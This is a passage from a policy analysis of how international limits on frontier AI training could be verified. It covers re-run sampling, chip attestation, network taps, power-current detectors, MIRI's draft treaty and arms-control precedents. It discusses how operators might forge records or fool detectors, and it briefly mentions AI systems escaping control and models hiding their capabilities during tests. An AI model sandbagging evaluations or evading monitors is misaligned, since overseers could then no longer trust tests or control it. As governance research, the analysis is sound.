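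The 95 percent figure rests on three assumptions that a real inspection may not meet. The first is that the operator doesn't know which segments the verifier will pick, which is why it has to hand over the hashes first. The second is that every false segment fails its re-run. If a skilled forger gets half through, the chance of detection falls to 78 percent. The third is that every honest segment passes. If one in a thousand fails because of hardware noise, 300 checks on an honest developer have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the verifier would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

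The formula covers only the segments on the list, so sampling would miss a run that the operator never declared. The chip inspections are meant to catch such runs, which would leave hashes that match no record.

Shavit calculated how many chips a verifier would need to inspect to have a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if each chip logged a sample about every ten days. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, inspecting 60 chips a year would be enough to catch a run that reached twice the limit. With a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, the verifier would need to inspect 24,300 chips a year, about a quarter of the owner's total.

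He also estimated that finding runs of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many frontier chips as he assumed, and the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to total computing power.

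### Forged records and exempt chips

Shavit describes his scheme as a set of open problems, and forged records may be the hardest of them. The operator knows the true record and might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the run. The technique of re-running segments comes from research on proving who owns a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool early versions of it.

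As a defence, Shavit suggests that every run start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, and that the operator commit to its data and settings before training begins. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data as it trains, so the operator cannot commit to that data in advance. This problem has grown since 2023 because developers have moved more of their compute to reinforcement learning.

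AI chips can also run other heavy computations, such as climate models. Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other work, so the scheme would have to exclude some chips until someone found one. An operator could then claim that a forbidden training run was a weather forecast. The verifier needs evidence of what a chip is doing that doesn't come from the operator's records. Most research since then has looked for it in the chip's security features, network traffic and power supply.

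| Source of evidence | What it could show | Whom the verifier must trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run segments | That the declared data and code produced the declared model | Whoever built and guards the trusted cluster | Research methods, none of them proof against forgery |
| Secure hardware and attestation | Which software and data produced a result | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
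| Network taps | What data passed between servers or left the site | The makers of the taps and the guards at the site | Designed, with some parts already on the market |
| Power sensors | Whether chips did different or additional work | The sensor's maker and whoever supervised the reference recordings | Tested on single chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | That a server ran only permitted work | The makers and inspectors of the enclosure and its processor | Designed |

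### Secure hardware

Attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of its own identity and state, can also cover the software it runs. Two features make that record more credible. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated while a program uses them, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read them. Together, they could produce a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. Baker and colleagues say that a limited open-source version exists, and that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential computing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on a model without exposing it.

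Evidence from the chip itself is the most direct available, because the chip did the work. It is also the easiest to doubt, because the operator has years to attack the chip in its own building and the verifier may not trust the company that designed it. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024 alone. Some hardware flaws cannot be fixed once the chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

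Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and think features already on the market could soon cover an important part of the world's AI compute. The two views fit different cases. Existing features may be enough for domestic law, because a company that faces prosecution for fraud probably won't attack its own chips to deceive a regulator. But a state that wants to break a treaty has the money and specialists to attempt such an attack.

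### Network traffic

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and a tap on their cables can record it. A tap close to the chips records more, but the links between neighbouring chips use proprietary technology and carry terabytes a second. The cables between servers are easier to reach, but they still carry about 100 gigabytes a second. Recording all of that would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can store only samples or hashes.

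*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping a data centre's traffic at the edge, where everything sent to or from the outside world passes. A gateway there hashes all data that enters or leaves and sends the hashes to the verifier, who can later demand the data behind any hash for examination in a secure facility. The gateway also rewrites parts of each message and changes its timing, because an operator could otherwise use these to hide information. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

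The gateway would make it hard to get a secret model's weights or answers out of the building, as long as guards make sure that nothing leaves through another cable, a radio link or drives carried out by hand. It would not stop the secret training run itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. The full system also requires the operator to store everything that passes through the gateway for as long as it may have to prove compliance.

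### Power and other physical measurements

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one to answer questions (inference), and a sensor outside the chip can record the pattern without access to any data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current over 23.4 hours of work. He gave his detector examples of only the declared work, inference and idle time, and had it flag anything different.

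The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test on a separate day, short bursts of training interrupted the inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Other researchers had taught classifiers to tell training from inference by showing them examples of both. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), according to Kimpson, reached 97 percent accuracy from measurements of current on families of models that their classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98 percent using data that nine types of chip report about themselves. Both classifiers did much worse against some disguises missing from their examples, and in one case detection fell to 43 percent. A detector trained only on the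 declared work doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the disguise. But Kimpson did not test the disguise that had been most effective in the earlier studies, or an operator who adapts to the detector.

The method depends on a recording of the chip doing only the declared work. If the operator also trains a model during that recording, the monitor may miss later training without raising any false alarms that would reveal the problem. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training that the verifier knows about. An alarm shows that the chip did something other than the declared work. This doesn't prove a violation, since there may be an innocent explanation.

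The experiment was also tiny by frontier standards. The model had 168 million parameters, and frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips. One alarm in 8.8 hours would become about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips. A single alarm is too little to establish a rate, and a verifier could wait until many chips raised the alarm together. But someone will have to show that this works on a full cluster before inspectors can rely on it.

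A verifier can also use power readings to estimate how much computation a cluster did, then subtract the declared work. The error in this estimate determines how much computation can stay hidden. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an error of 10 percent could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is three times the European threshold. Kimpson cites his work with Baker and Graham, in which they found that the limit on hidden compute is much lower when the verifier can re-run the declared work. Re-running shows that the declared work is real, and the power readings then show how much capacity was left for anything else.

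### Hardware that enforces the rules

Some researchers want hardware that prevents violations as well as revealing them. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would place a vetted device next to the AI chips to check the data they exchange. In the more ambitious versions, a tamper-proof enclosure would surround the whole server, and the device would block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues point out that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

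Unlike sensors, locks on servers would still work at a secret site, so a state would gain little by hiding locked servers there. But whoever controls the locks could also use them as a weapon, and the same is true of the operating licences that Bill Foster has proposed for American chips. The designers suggest requiring several parties to approve any decision to block a workload. Operators may still worry that a flaw in the locks could shut down a data centre that is following the rules.

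### How soon the technology could be ready

Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, tried to reach conclusions that would survive bad luck. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
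- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues still find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources, for example in a joint research centre. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but the researchers expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. The researchers are much less optimistic about AI-enabled weapons, because these move around and no military wants a rival to examine them.

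Harack and colleagues describe two ways to verify computation in data centres. One uses the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other uses new network hardware and secure enclosures. Both need a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where software can compare the operator's real data with the hashes. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to design, produce and spread. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, although Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network hardware at scale.

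Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and power or other physical sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state would not have to rely on any single method for its security. If three layers each independently had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 94 percent.

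However, the failures may be related. The taps and the sensors both need trusted chips to analyse what they collect, so an attack on those chips could defeat both. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The timescale of months that Harack and colleagues mention seems optimistic for anything beyond a pilot. Baker and colleagues note that precise checks may need a sensor or a tap for every chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. They recommend pilots, then attacks by the best available hackers, and only then mass production. Private funders gave $4.1 million for research on FlexHEGs in 2024 and expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on hardware mechanisms in 2025. This is a small budget for such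 a programme, and the Institute for Progress wants the government to pay for more. Kimpson's test, published three years after Shavit's paper, covered one chip. Checks on large data centres in cooperative countries therefore seem possible within five years, provided governments start soon and pay for them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The review cites Brundage and colleagues, who defined four levels of assurance for AI audits. They consider the highest level not yet feasible, as it combines short-notice inspections, attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

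### Undeclared chips and dispersed training

All of these methods examine chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheat will choose the weakest part of a scheme, so strict monitoring of declared data centres may push a forbidden run elsewhere. They propose tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard, with registries, cameras and random inspections. This is much easier for new chips than for those already sold. Shavit conceded in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of older chips lacked the features his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to find them. Because of those chips, his scheme cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size. That threshold has probably risen since, because manufacturers have sold millions more.

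Training spread across many sites is easier to hide. If twenty small sites can do the work of a large one, a treaty has to cover small sites too, as Harack and colleagues assume. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps on their government's orders. Shavit would count all their chips as if they had one owner. This keeps the chance of catching the run the same but requires more inspections. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could combine a little spare capacity in known data centres with a few hidden chips. They suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall limit, so that the two together cannot exceed it.

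Progress in algorithms and chips is harder to address, because it keeps reducing the amount of hardware a forbidden model requires. Baker and colleagues want verification to cover the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences before others catch up. They do not think it can keep any particular capability out of reach forever. A lasting prohibition would require more, such as limits on making chips or on research.

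### Secrets and suspect hardware

States will also ask whether the verifier could steal what it examines. The trusted cluster is meant to prevent this by letting the operator control everything that leaves the building, while the verifier makes sure that the machines inside are genuine. If each test returns only a pass or a fail, very little can leak. A thousand results amount to 125 bytes, while a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes.

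The greater risk is that someone breaks in, bribes a member of staff or hides a transmitter in the equipment. The operator already runs these risks in its own data centres, but a neutral site that holds material from several states would be an especially attractive target. The limit on answers also makes it harder for a person to investigate when a test gives an unclear result. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day investigate instead, since the operator could erase their memory afterwards, but it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough. For military users, Harack and colleagues propose research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and the military could then move to a secret location.

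Suspicion of the hardware itself is harder to overcome. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China would have reason to fear that any of them used for verification had a hidden function. The United States would have the same concern about Huawei's chips. Inspectors can take a sample chip apart layer by layer and compare it with the published design, but this destroys the chip, and the design may contain the hidden function. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

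The best reply so far is to rely on simpler equipment, such as sensors and network devices. These don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could make them together in older factories and take samples apart to check them. The trusted cluster is an exception, because it needs fast AI chips to re-run training. The verifier could have the operator's code converted to run on chips from its own suppliers, then compare the results. A chip with a hidden function would have to produce nearly the same results as a chip without one, which would limit the harm the function could do.

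Even a verifier who knew exactly which model an operator had trained might not know whether the model was dangerous. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, using physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable measurement can yet detect a harmful outcome before it happens. A rule against models that would deceive their users gives the trusted cluster nothing definite to check. Until the tests improve, states that want verifiable rules will have to accept cruder ones, such as rules about total FLOP or forbidden training data.

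## What an international agreement would require of its parties

The most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI relies on crude limits of this kind. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they expect superintelligence to escape human control. Any such agreement must specify what the parties promise, how others can check that they comply, who decides disputes, what happens to a violator, how to treat states that do not join, and how the limits end.

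### Limits on training and chips

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without seeking approval. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report its plans in advance, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must agree in writing before the run starts. The parties forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because developers have released the weights of many large models and nobody can recall them.

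These limits are far below current practice. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the maximum compute, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the maximum. The drafters would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They therefore set the maximum below the level at which they expect danger, to leave some margin for better algorithms.

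The parties must also ensure that any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners of large data centres can leave their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters may have to move theirs to a larger site and use them remotely. Each party must register its chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that new chips enter the register as they are made.

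The drafters set the threshold at 16 H100s to match the training limits. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unobserved, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

The drafters admit that clusters this small are hard to find, and their timetable for finding them is inconsistent. The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, while the plan in the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100s. The longer period seems more realistic, but it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips. However, most of the world's AI chips are in large sites that the plan covers within ten days.

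### Limits on research and how to check them

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the drafters' rate of a threefold saving each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below the reporting limit, and 16 H100s could do it in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

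The agreement would also restrict research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. The parties would not be allowed to fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a specialised model may also work for a general one.

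Research on algorithms may need few chips, so inspectors would have to rely largely on monitoring people. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

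The draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials, but a researcher who knew of a secret government project would be unlikely to mention it in front of that government. In another version, *Article IX*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency conducts the interviews, and the text does not mention oversight by the home state. But this version also calls for monitoring researchers' whereabouts, which would make it harder for a potential witness to leave.

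The draft's whistleblower protections could help here. They cover employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, as well as family members put at risk by the report. Parties must prevent retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment. Contracts that would stop such a report are void, including non-disparagement agreements, in which workers promise not to criticise their employer. Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. Mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing their identity without authority, is itself a violation.

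The drafters point out that the IAEA's nuclear safeguards offer informants no comparable protection from their own governments. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for verification between states at every size of cluster, based on judgement rather than measurement. Only mandatory reports and sales records get the same rating. A state that is already running a forbidden project is unlikely to keep its promise not to punish the person who exposed it. Asylum matters most for that person, but it only helps once they have left the country.

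The research limits also leave a gap that has widened since the agreement was drafted. In August 2025, the drafters did not think that existing models could contribute much to creating superintelligence, so the draft lets people keep using them. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems were helping to build their successors. The drafters had conceded that such systems would require controls on inference too, which would be more invasive. In the conference version, published in July 2026, they still describe the agreement as technically sufficient if implemented today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. Even if inspectors could tell training from inference, they would have to find out whether the inference was being used for banned research.

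### Who decides, and what happens to a violator

An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It acts only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body runs the registers and inspections. Its head can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

When someone reports a suspicious site, the council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that may be undeclared. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

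Because the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The veto presumably makes the draft easier for both powers to sign. It also means that each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to detect violations by the other, so the draft gives both governments everything the technical body collects.

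A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, demand that the party give up chips, or call for sanctions. This timetable may be too slow for a state that openly breaks the limits. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in five days. Resident inspectors should notice much sooner, but they cannot shut the chips down on their own.

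The draft therefore lets any party act on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the party must first try sanctions and other pressure. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat has gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action. The drafters cite as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

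The proposal would state the threat of force openly, on the grounds that many agreements leave it implicit and that an explicit threat deters violations and allows limits on the use of force. This is reasonable when the threat is against a small state without powerful allies. Between the United States and China, the threat is much less believable, because an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers whatever the treaty's terms on retaliation. The attacker would also act on its own judgement of the evidence, which the council would review only after the attack.

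### How likely detection has to be

A simple calculation shows why an agreement depends so heavily on detection. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses S if others detect it, and that keeping the agreement counts as zero. If p is the probability of detection, keeping the agreement pays when

p × S > (1 − p) × G

which is the same as

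p > G / (G + S)

With G = 4 and S = 6, the probability of detection must exceed 40 percent. The required probability rises to 80 percent if the state comes to believe that a lead in AI would be decisive and G rises to 24, or if G stays at 4 but other states are willing to impose a penalty of only 1. Better sensors are therefore not enough on their own, because an inspection system that is good enough in one political situation may be too weak in another.

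Insiders could account for much of the probability of detecting a secret project. If each person on a project independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, a project with 51 people would have just over a 40 percent chance of being detected. But a government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chance could be far lower.

The calculation leaves out timing, which may matter most. If a violation is discovered only after the forbidden model is finished, the model may have made its owner too strong to punish. The calculation also leaves out false accusations, which reduce the reward for honesty, and it treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. A state that expects its rival to cheat may cheat as well, even if it would prefer that both complied.

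This fear of losing a race gives states a reason both to want an agreement and to break it. Monitoring can reassure a state that acts out of fear by showing that its rival is not secretly ahead. It does less to restrain a state that simply wants to win, which must expect a serious penalty for cheating if it is to be deterred. The drafters respond that nobody wins this race, because a superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. For leaders who believe this, G may even be negative, which would leave them no reason to cheat. An agreement is harder to secure when one government believes this and the other only claims to.

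### States that stay outside

If only cautious states sign, reckless ones may overtake them. MIRI answered this objection in a post on the forum LessWrong and described other ways non-signatories could weaken an agreement. Researchers could move to those states, companies could shift banned projects there, and firms free of the rules could undercut those that follow them. Non-signatories could also improve algorithms until they needed few chips.

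MIRI's main reply is that members would control the supply of chips. They would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would have access to the coalition's monitored computing power, and poorer members would get help with their costs. The coalition could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Researchers who joined a banned project abroad would risk arrest, and funded posts in safer fields would make researchers more expensive for outsiders to hire. An outside state that still came close to superintelligence could face the same sabotage or attack that a member would.

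This is a strong reply if the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries all take part. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without being a formal party, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The reply is much weaker against a country that already has many chips, so the coalition would have to persuade such countries to join early. An embargo could also lead countries outside the coalition to build their own chip industries, as export controls have led China to do. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it expects that a country with few chips would need many years to reach that point.

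### Less demanding designs

Under the proposal, governments would adopt these requirements in stages. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would also start tracking their own chips. They would next set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before putting the full agreement into force. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and, eventually, building superintelligence with care.

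MIRI's *Summary* of the draft answers the objection that the political will is missing by arguing that many policies lack it until a crisis or a shift in opinion changes that. This is a good reason to prepare a text, but it is little evidence that this one will ever find support. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came.

An agreement to notify other states of incidents would require the least of its parties. They would set up an incident channel, a direct line for two governments to warn each other of a serious AI incident. A timely warning could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Such an agreement would need almost no inspection and reveal few secrets. But a government could choose not to report an embarrassing failure, and the agreement would not slow AI development.

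Red lines go further by forbidding particular uses or capabilities. A ban on a use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, requires the parties to give up little because they can keep developing better models. But others may learn of a violation only after the harm, and the source of a cyberattack can be hard to prove. A ban on a capability would apply earlier. It might cover systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. This would target the danger more directly than a limit on FLOP, but it needs tests that remain reliable when a developer wants its model to look weaker than it is.

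A treaty that allows development on conditions falls between red lines and a halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and puts forward a "conditional AI safety treaty". Above a compute threshold, a developer would have to pass audits of its model, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

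| Design | What the parties promise | Main evidence | Who decides | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No training above 10^24 FLOP and no research towards superintelligence | Chip registers, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Conditional treaty | No development above a threshold without acceptable audits | Tests of models and audits of companies | A network of AI safety institutes | An order to pause |
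| Red lines | No use or capability of a specified kind | Tests, or investigation after the event | Depends on the agreement | Public blame or sanctions |
| Incident notification | Prompt warning of serious incidents | The warning, checked against other intelligence | Each government | Loss of trust |

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add a level at which nobody could train them.

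The conditional treaty would preserve more of the benefits of AI than a halt, but it would depend heavily on its audits. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that model testing is an immature science and cannot certify that a model is safe. They cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

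The effect of a conditional treaty depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators must prove danger, they will rarely be able to order a pause in time. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have proposed that developers prove safety instead, but nobody may be able to do so for the most advanced models, in which case the treaty would in practice halt their development. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so national institutes would also have to accept one another's results. Rival countries would have to trust each other's auditors or find a way to check them.

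### When the limits should end

If the parties cannot say when a limit will end, some may refuse to accept it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the neglected question of when a limit should end, assuming an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute. He reviewed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that would end once a stated goal was met. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

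Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria. The most important is how accurately the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, followed by how much freedom it leaves to states, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked in other treaties. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it arrives whether or not the danger has fallen, and companies can prepare in advance to race once the limits expire. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, but there is no agreed measure of it.

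An absence of accidents would be easier to measure, but models below the cap may behave well even if larger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Another condition could be the creation of a single global AI project, which would ease competition but might require unprecedented cooperation. The parties could instead ask a council of experts to decide, though governments might not accept its view of the risks.

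An AI system can also pass a technical test that it would fail under broader testing. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten set tasks. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties to a treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

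Finke recommends that the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the parties could respond in time if an outsider started to build one.

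The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder, and leaving would hardly free a state from the treaty's limits. The treaty has no end date, and its suggested conditions for lifting the limits include years of demonstrated success in making AI safe and an expert consensus on the methods. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, destroy its covered chips and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad. After that, other states may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence.

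Finke's version would probably attract more signatories, because they would give up less. But a party that wanted the limits to end could refuse to agree to any conditions and then refuse the extension. It might be better for the limits to continue by default while the parties negotiate, with a longer notice period for any party that wants to leave. A government that doubts the danger would be less likely to accept those terms.

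### Precedents from arms control

Supporters of an agreement can cite treaties with numerical limits and intrusive inspections. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap warships. Under the START treaty, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and the parties shared data from missile tests. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. States will therefore accept close supervision when they consider the danger great enough.

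Such limits have also failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a weapon. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, which counts as success for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be a failure for superintelligence if a single one would be as dangerous as the drafters believe.

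The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to limits on research, because a weapons programme can look like ordinary science. The convention has no inspectorate, and Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated it. In the calculation above, p was too low. Large training runs are easier to detect than a secret biology laboratory, but work on algorithms may be harder to detect.

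States also tend to leave treaties when the limits become inconvenient. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that it could build missile defences. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired after Russia had suspended its participation. Even so, these treaties restrained their parties for years first, and a few years of restraint on AI may be very valuable if researchers use them to make AI safer. In one respect, though, limits on AI would be harder to maintain than limits on weapons, because frontier models earn money and help in many kinds of work, whereas a government loses no tax revenue by scrapping a warhead.

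### Forgone benefits and abuse of power

The drafters concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Companies could keep selling access to existing models and developing specialised tools, but they could not train better general models that might speed up medicine or science. The ban on more efficient chips would also make the remaining legal uses more expensive.

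They answer that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, which they cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The respondents were giving opinions, with no past cases from which to estimate the odds. Someone who accepts the 10 percent figure and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk should accept very large economic losses, but not someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand or expects a halt to drive the work into secret military laboratories. The drafters allow that even a five-year pause, which would mean much smaller losses, might reduce the risk substantially.

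Authoritarian governments could also abuse the agreement. It concentrates computing power in a few places, gives officials records of who trains what, and tells them where AI researchers work. A government could use these powers against its critics and cite the treaty as justification. The drafters reply that continuing the race is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison assumes that someone can build and control a superintelligence, which the drafters otherwise doubt.

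Their more practical reply is to limit the powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several states. Shared control would make it harder for one government to manipulate the chip registers. It would protect researchers less, since the United States and China would each want to track the other's AI experts and would have little interest in protecting those experts' privacy.

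## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have adopted only the mildest of these designs, and only in outline. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. No commitment to slow development, or to let outsiders verify what happens in data centres, had become public. The EU AI Act comes closest to common rules on frontier AI. It applies across the European Union's 27 members, and the European Commission can enforce it with fines. Outside the EU, most of the commitments states have accepted are loose, with no way to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring them.

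### The talks of 2024

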